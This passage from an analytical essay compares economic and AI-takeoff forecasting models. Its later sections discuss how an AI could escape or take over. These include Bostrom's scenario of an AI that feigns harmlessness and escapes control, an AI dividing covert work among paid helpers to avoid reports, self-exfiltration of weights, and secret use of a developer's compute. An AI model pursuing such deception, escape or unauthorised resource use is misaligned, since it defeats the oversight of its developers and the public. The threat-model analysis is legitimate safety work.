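Here A is software efficiency and θ (theta) is a constant. The equation has no term for AI researchers. If an AI system could do a scientist's job for a thousandth of the salary, software in the model would improve no faster unless spending also rose. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by two of Epoch AI's writers (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), concludes that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, is not possible in GATE. Software could improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

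The planner can't turn money into chips at a constant price, either. If the world tries to expand its stock quickly, shortages in the supply chain raise the cost. With an adjustment period of one year, GATE's rule amounts to

average cost ÷ normal price = ((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χ × x)

where x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, and χ (chi) determines how steeply costs rise. GATE uses values of χ above 2. If χ is 3, adding 10% to the stock costs about 10% more than the normal price. Adding 100% costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding 300% costs seven times as much. Actuation thus enters the model as a cost. Chip plants and their suppliers can expand quickly if somebody pays enough.

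Output can grow very quickly well before AI can do every task. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do 50 to 70% of them. A rough calculation with GATE's default settings shows why. If AI does 30% of tasks in unlimited amounts and all human workers move to the rest, the effective supply of labour rises about 2.5-fold, even though the remaining tasks limit the total. If labour accounts for 60% of production and the stock of machines stays the same, output rises by about 70%, or roughly 20% a year if spread over three years.

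That calculation assumes that AI without a body can replace workers in every task, as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter introduction to the model, acknowledges. Many of those tasks would need robots, and even Denain and Rivière's more optimistic estimate is only about ten million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, in a world with billions of workers. The model therefore leaves out much of the difficulty of replacing manual labour, although it includes the difficulty of making chips.

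Other results also suggest the model is too optimistic. Its best investment plan for 2025 is to spend $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho reduced the share to about 15% by assuming that investors were unsure how much AI could automate and that developers captured only part of the benefits of their research, but this was still far more than anybody was spending. By default the model also predicts that the economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

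Potlogea and Ho still think the general result is informative, because growth remains high when they add obstacles. In the model, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, even if investors are uncertain, developers can't capture all the benefits, and workers can't change jobs. None of these obstacles is a shortage of robots, so the result is little help in judging how much such a shortage would matter.

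### Adding one feedback loop at a time

GATE can't show what happens if AI does research but little else changes, and the *AI 2027* forecast can't show the effect of adding more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines the two approaches by expanding the feedback loop in three stages. AI first improves only its own software, then improves chip technology as well, and finally also expands chip production.

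The software stage needs research ability and an existing stock of chips, and it accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Once AI also designs better chips, each improvement in software or hardware lets the world run more automated researchers, who can work on both. In the simplest equations, the two returns add up. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, neither loop would accelerate alone, but the combined return is 1.2, so progress accelerates when both loops run together.

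In the production stage, if machines can build and run more chip plants, the number of chips can grow exponentially without any new discoveries. Almost any steady improvement in technology would then make the growth rate rise over time. This stage requires the means to act in the world on a very large scale, including in the mines, power stations and machine builders that supply the plants.

Each added feedback loop makes acceleration more likely but slows the process. A new chip design, for example, improves only chips that have not yet been made. A fast takeoff in capability is therefore most plausible through software. If r for software is well below 1, the other loops could still produce a takeoff, but probably over years.

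*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research fields. Better technology in one field can speed up research in others, and higher output can pay for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and hardware research by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. If only software improves, its research speeds up by only 0.6% for each 1% improvement, so growth slows down. If both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. With more fields, researchers put all these effects into a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which is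 1.1 in this example. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue exceeds 1.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate software research completely and other sectors by only 5%. The equations then reach infinity within six years. The 5% figure suggests that AI would not need to run most of the economy for the wider feedback loops to matter. Full automation of software research provides most of the feedback, and a little automation elsewhere adds more.

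Six years is a long time for a fast takeoff, though. In the simplest equations of this kind, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. If the simulation followed that curve over the full six years, progress would take about 5.4 years to become ten times as fast as at the start. Growth would be fairly ordinary for most of the takeoff, then very rapid in the final few months if no limit intervened.

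The result also depends on the pace of automation, and would not hold if the last few per cent of research tasks took a decade to automate.

### Automating factories or automating laboratories

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review first issued in 2023, Philip Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek find that automating production alone raises economic growth sharply, while automating research alone may not. This seems to contradict the models in which research ability matters most, but it answers a question about output. A standard growth equation shows how both can be right:

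Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is human labour. A now stands for the technology of the whole economy, not just AI software. The exponent α (alpha) is about a third, so doubling the machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about 26%.

If machines can do all the work in production, the equation becomes Y = A × K, and doubling the machines doubles the output. The economy then grows at a rate of

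growth = share of output invested × A − share of machines that wears out

Suppose people invest a quarter of output, machines produce a third of their own value each year, and a twentieth of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 3.3% a year. If technology becomes twice as good, growth rises to 11.7%, and another doubling raises it to 28%. Ordinary technological progress, which now keeps growth roughly steady, would make growth accelerate in this economy.

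Suppose instead that machines do all the research but people still do their share of production. More output pays for more machines, which do more research, and better technology raises output. But the shortage of workers in factories, hospitals and building sites limits each round. With the equation above, growth accelerates only if r for the economy's technology exceeds 1 − α, or about two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues note that in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. So r is quite possibly too low, in which case automated laboratories would bring a burst of discoveries but no lasting acceleration in output.

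We can't infer much from either result about whether AI itself could become superhuman. Software can improve without more workers in a car factory, so the shortage of workers that limits output does not limit the software loop.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop with current data. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their condition, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

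return to research × effect of AI's ability on research effort × effect of software on AI's ability > 1

One analysis puts the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The feedback loop between AI's ability and research effort can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

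The actual gain appears smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff thought Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, so each round of the feedback loop adds less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

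Anthropic's staff have since informally put the multiplier at about 12, which would mean it tripled in the six months after April. If the index has been rising by 15 points a year, the pace used in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the multiplier grew by about 16% per point, just above the threshold. But these surveys measure only the contribution of labour. If labour accounts for half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, the 16% falls to about 8% and the earlier 9% to about 4%. The loop may thus have become about twice as strong while remaining too weak to sustain itself, though two informal surveys are thin evidence for either claim.

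The other two numbers are also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research unless software also improves faster. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

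Even a self-sustaining loop could improve only a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. This is Reed's objection in mathematical form. It implies that a measured acceleration in AI research would not by itself show that AI was becoming superhuman in general.

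A fuller version of the model includes actuation. When AI raises economic output, it also brings in money for training compute, research compute and data, which improve AI further. The equation multiplies each of these economic effects by how strongly output responds to AI's ability. If output doesn't respond at all, these effects are zero and only the software loop remains.

The response is hard to detect in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. But "output" can also mean the revenue of a single AI company, which has generally grown about threefold a year. A developer can sell access to its models and rent more chips without waiting for AI to transform factories. This is a modest form of actuation, and people at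 the company still do most of it. The main calibration leaves out the economic loops, partly because the large ones are slower than the software loop.

### The weights side by side

In the table, "required" means the forecast result does not occur without the condition, and "speeds things up" means the result could still occur without it, but more slowly. "Absent" means the model leaves the condition out or holds it fixed.

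Models of capability give little weight to the means to act in the world, because they forecast only when AI will be able to do the work. Models of output generally give it much more weight, because output doesn't rise until the work is done. GATE is a partial exception, since it includes the cost of expanding chip production but assumes that AI can replace manual workers without robots.

The models also share authors and equations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. Davidson wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Halperin, Korinek and Trammell each worked on two.

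| Model | What it forecasts | Research ability | Compute | Actuation | Assumption that does most work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI goes from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, with a 50% chance of under three years | Speeds things up | Required | Little effect on capability, large effect on the economy | How much computation it takes to train human-level AI |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Superhuman programmers lead to superintelligence, with each doubling of research speed shorter than the last | Required | Absent: stock held fixed | Absent | How much each milestone speeds up research |
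| AI Futures Model | Automated coding leads to superintelligence, with a 26% chance of under a year on Lifland's settings | Required | Speeds things up, and required if research taste improves too slowly | Absent, but the developers adjust for it | How quickly AI's research taste improves |
| GATE | Growth above 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks | Absent: spending drives research | Required | Included for chips and equipment, absent for robots | AI can replace any worker without a body |
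| Forethought's three types | AI progress accelerates through software, chip technology or chip production | Required | Existing stock for software, new chips for the other types | Required for chip production | Whether the returns in the loops add up to more than 1 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | A singularity within six years in one simulation | Required | Speeds things up through better hardware | Speeds things up through output that pays for research | How fast automation advances |
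| Trammell and Korinek | Economic growth rises sharply if machines take over production | Speeds things up, but may not be enough alone | Absent as a separate input | Required | How well machines can replace workers |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, though the loop is getting stronger | Required | Absent in the calibration, speeds things up in the fuller version | Absent in the calibration, speeds things up in the fuller version | How much research effort each gain in ability adds |

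## Could an AI that meets one condition obtain the others?

An AI that does excellent autonomous research could help to meet two other proposed conditions for a fast takeoff, enough compute and the means to act in the world. Its company can raise money for chips, and the AI can help to design better robots. A forecaster who thinks a takeoff needs all three conditions therefore can't just estimate a chance for each and multiply them. That is valid only if the conditions are independent, so that meeting one makes the others neither more nor less likely. With invented chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, multiplying would give about 0.34 and make a takeoff look unlikely.

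To allow for this, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of each later condition given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose the chance that AI learns to do research by itself is still 0.8, the chance that it then has enough compute is 0.9, and the chance that an AI with both gains the means to act is also 0.9. The chance that all three conditions hold is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65.

The links between the conditions don't explain all of that increase. The chance of meeting all three conditions can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one, so overall chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 can't give a combined chance above 0.6. A forecaster who arrives at 0.65 must also have decided that 0.7 and 0.6 were too low, perhaps because those estimates left out the help that AI itself would give.

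Links between the conditions can also lower the chance of meeting all three. If autonomous AI research alarmed governments into restricting chips and robots, the chance of then gaining enough compute might drop to 0.5, the chance of gaining the means to act after that to 0.4, and the chance of all three to 0.16. The chance also depends on the period considered. An AI with research ability and compute might have a 0.9 chance of gaining large-scale means to act within ten years, but only a 0.1 chance within one. The chance of meeting all three conditions within one year would then be about 0.07.

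### Is automated research enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that an AI able to do research autonomously would also gain computing power and the means to act in the world. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "automating AI research is all it takes to kick off extraordinary feedback loops". He argued that because AI research happens entirely on computers, AI can take it over before it can do physical work such as operating robots or handling laboratory animals.

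Aschenbrenner expected that by about 2027, developers' chips could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, which would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected them to first remove whatever still kept AI from doing other cognitive work, then solve robotics and speed up the rest of science, leading to an industrial explosion.

He accepts that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the researchers down a great deal. His argument only requires them to use the same chips ten times as effectively as people do. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. But the argument assumes a company that already has an enormous number of chips, so at most it shows that research ability is enough for an AI that already has compute.

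*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim with a growth model. Growth becomes explosive in the model if

0.5 × f(other research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5 × f(hardware research) > 1

where each f is the share of human work in that area that AI has taken over. If AI does all the software research and nothing else, the sum is 1, exactly at the threshold. The weight on software is uncertain, since the estimates behind it run from 0.825 for a chess program to about 1.3 for other software. Automating AI software research could thus fall on either side of the line. If AI also does 5% of the research on chip hardware, the sum rises to 1.25.

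This supports a weaker version of Aschenbrenner's claim, in which AI automates all of software research and a little of the work elsewhere. The model gives hardware a large weight because of Moore's law, the long and regular improvement of computer chips, which may not continue at the same return on effort. The model also assumes that spending produces working chips without construction delays and that nobody refuses to sell them. The condition therefore helps to show whether growth could explode, but not whether it would do so within a year.

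### From research to money and chips

Research ability greatly helps a company obtain computing power. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* describes an economic feedback loop in which profitable AI attracts more money for research, which leads to better AI and more profit. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky had imagined a sudden version in which somebody demonstrates a promising prototype, investors provide another $100 million, and the money buys a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would increase intelligence anywhere near a thousandfold, but he didn't think anyone could rule out a large jump.

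Investors are now funding self-improving AI before anyone has shown that it works. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. Another company, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first, and Google is supplying the company with computing power.

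However, only a project that starts small could increase its computing power a thousandfold. A developer that already used 5% of the world's AI chips could grow at most 20-fold, even if every other owner rented it all their chips.

Research skill does not automatically bring access to chips. Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury points out that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people at the leading companies produce most of the progress in their algorithms. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that many of them worked on other problems and didn't know what the companies had learned in private. Either way, the academics' skill did not get them as many chips as a leading company has. Researchers who want chips have to convince the owners that they will profit from the research, which is easier for a company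 with paying customers.

Compute can also make up for a lack of research ability. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky argues that AI requires no fixed amount of hardware, and that better hardware reduces how much researchers need to understand. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through vast trial and error and no understanding. A developer with many chips may therefore automate research sooner than its scientific insight alone would allow.

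### From research to better robots

Aschenbrenner used to think that slow progress in robotics would limit AI's effect on the world. He changed his mind because he came to think that the hardware was nearly ready and the remaining problem was machine learning. Language models learned from internet text, but there is no comparable collection of robot movements. Automated researchers would have to find methods that need less movement data, for example by starting with models that already understand images and letting them practise in simulations.

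He still allows for a delay of up to a few years. Somebody has to solve the learning problem, test the robots in the physical world and manufacture the first large batch before robots can build factories themselves. Better software could improve existing robots almost at once, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. An AI that can do research is therefore likely to obtain capable robots within a decade, but unlikely to have large numbers of them within a year.

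In Aschenbrenner's timetable, AI could go from fully automated research to superintelligence in less than a year, so most of the robots would arrive afterwards. They would result from the capability takeoff without helping to cause it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same order in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can speed up research to produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

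### From factories to more chips

An AI that ran many factories could eventually make its own chips, but ordinary factories would be little help at first because chip plants need specialised machines and very pure materials from suppliers all over the world. New plants also take years to build, so this is probably the slowest route from one condition to another, though it is nearly certain to work in the end.

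Better chip designs offer a faster route, because existing plants can make them. The world's stock of AI computing power now grows about 2.6-fold a year, so chips installed during a year make up about three fifths of the stock at the end of it. If a new design did twice as much computation per chip and went into all new production from the start of a year, the stock would grow 4.2-fold that year instead of 2.6-fold. An AI could contribute such a design without controlling any factories, as long as the chipmakers wanted to use it.

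Slow steps like these matter much more if the loop depends on them. Yudkowsky's chapter describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions, and in Fermi's reactor each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more. Nearly all the neutrons appear within a ten-thousandth of a second, and the rest, fewer than 1%, appear about ten seconds later. The reaction needed those late neutrons to keep growing, so its intensity doubled only every two minutes. If the early neutrons had been enough on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

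Yudkowsky used the story to show that a process can change very suddenly when its feedback passes 1. The story also illustrates how factories could affect a takeoff. If software research can sustain its own acceleration, factories add to the growth but don't set its pace. If it can't quite do so without new chips, it can still accelerate once factories supply them, but only about as fast as the factories allow.

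### Starting with only a message channel

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also considered an AI that nobody supplies with machines. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity in the AI's position. Humans, much cleverer than they are now, discover that they live in a computer simulation run by slow, dim aliens. Their only contact with the aliens is a pattern of flickering stars. Once they can reply, they persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, where they break into computers and read a few physics papers. They then send designs to laboratories that make the alien equivalent of proteins, and use stolen money to pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines.

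All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast. Aschenbrenner expects AI researchers to work at up to about 100 times human speed. At that speed, a million of them could do more than 800,000 years of work in three days, but no single line of thought could go further than a human could take it in 300 days. The story illustrates the advantage of fast thinking, but it greatly exaggerates how much thinking AI could do between one physical event and the next.

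Several of its steps have become easier since 2008. Developers routinely give AI agents internet access, AI can predict the shapes of many proteins, and companies sell synthetic DNA by post. But nobody has made a mixture that assembles itself into a general-purpose factory. Without that step, an AI with a helper and some vials would still have to obtain machines by ordinary means.

Bostrom's scenario relies less on one technology. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. An AI that was very good at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked. In the scenario, the AI first improves itself until it has all six superpowers. It then plans in secret, pretends to be harmless and, if necessary, escapes human control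 before it acts openly.

He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI with such abilities could obviously acquire chips and factories. It is much less clear whether an AI could develop these abilities with only the resources it started with, especially if it had to learn about markets and people by dealing with them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a more basic objection in a review that the guide quotes. Bostrom argues that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligent computer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no corresponding control. One commenter adds that people 20,000 years ago had roughly our intelligence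 but few of our abilities, because they lacked the knowledge later generations accumulated.

Yudkowsky's chapter partly answers this question by pointing out that human intelligence invented both guns and money, which some people consider more powerful than intelligence. An AI would also begin with most of humanity's written knowledge, so it would not have to repeat the 20,000 years of human learning. It would still have to repeat some of the practical learning, because much of what engineers and managers know has never been written down.

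### Can intelligence replace experiments?

The main objection to these scenarios is Amodei's point that experiments and construction take time, however intelligent the planner. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much an AI could learn from very little data. In *That Alien Message*, he writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

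He adds that general relativity might not be its leading hypothesis at that point. Three frames can suggest a theory, but choosing between theories that all fit them takes further observations. The basic laws of physics are also unusually simple, while a cell or a factory involves thousands of particular facts that no one can derive from those laws in practice. More intelligence should therefore reduce the number of experiments needed by a large factor, but by a much smaller one in biology and manufacturing than in physics.

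Another reply is that an AI needs only one new technology to work, and can choose the one that depends least on experiments. How much it helps to have several options depends on whether their chances of success are independent, as it did with the three conditions. If five technologies each have an independent 10% chance of working quickly, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. If all five depend on the same difficult step, such as building reliable molecular-scale machines, the chance stays close to 10%.

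### Paying people and persuading them

The easiest way for an AI to obtain the means to act in the world is to pay people. People already do jobs for clients they have never met, and most will work for an employer they don't admire. Aschenbrenner imagines a superintelligence that designs a biological weapon and pays someone in bitcoin to make it. He also imagines one that persuades generals and whole electorates, which is a much stronger claim.

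Leaders of large movements have usually relied on personal presence, a known record and years of building loyalty. An AI that communicates by text or video might lack all of these, and it is hard to practise leading a million people. But conversations with users give AI a lot of practice at persuading individuals. Some people have also ruled through a public figure who took their advice. An AI could do the same, but it would then depend on the figure's continued obedience.

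Secrecy makes large groups much harder to use. Suppose each helper has an independent 1% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten helpers and about 95% with 300. An AI could lower the risk by giving each person a harmless-looking part of the work, though somebody would still have to put the parts together. A developer's AI that hires openly doesn't have this problem and could direct thousands of workers as soon as it was a competent manager.

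### When the owners refuse

Money and property are useful only while other people recognise them. Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* discuss an AI that makes trillions of dollars by trading shares. One replies that governments would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. Banks can freeze accounts, cloud companies can switch off servers, and chipmakers can turn down orders. As an AI acquires more, these companies have more reason to look closely at who they are dealing with.

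Competition weakens this defence, because a cloud company that refuses a suspicious customer loses the sale to a rival. Aschenbrenner expects regulation and public resistance to slow many uses of AI, but thinks competition might force governments to remove the barriers in military production. Refusal is therefore most likely to work against an AI that acts without permission, because its customers and suppliers share an interest in stopping it. It is much less likely to work against a company or government that wants to expand.

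### Supplied by a developer or acting alone

A developer supplies its AI with chips, electricity and access to staff. An AI acting alone would have to obtain these itself, possibly while people tried to shut it down. RepliBench, a benchmark built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. The AI would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), install itself on other computers, and acquire money or compute to keep running.

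Even if the AI succeeded at all of these, it would have few resources for research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a customer could rent about $30 million worth of computing power without a significant wait. That is about 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on compute between July and September 2026. An escaped AI with that budget could probably run many copies of itself and do serious damage through hacking, but it would be competing with developers that had hundreds of times as much compute. Hanson's objection to the idea of a small team overtaking the world is now somewhat weaker against large companies, but it applies almost unchanged to this AI. The AI could try to steal more chips, but large thefts are easier to notice.

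An AI might do better to stay where it was and secretly use its developer's chips. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that AI agents have already reached outside systems during tests, and that METR expected unauthorised deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. These are signs that AI is getting better at the first steps towards using compute without permission, but running a large research programme without anyone noticing the missing compute would be much harder.

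Many takeoff forecasts consider only an AI that has its developer's support. *AI 2027*'s takeoff model, Chan and colleagues' calculation and Forethought's estimates all start with a company that uses its own chips for automated research. A forecaster may reasonably give such a company a 0.9 chance of obtaining enough compute, but can't use the same figure for an AI that has escaped with a copy of its weights.

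A developer might also give an AI resources gradually, first chips, then a budget, and later robots and factories, because each step was profitable and the AI had behaved well so far. If the AI then stopped following instructions, it would already have most of what Yudkowsky's AI had to obtain through a message channel, and it would be too late for the owners to refuse.
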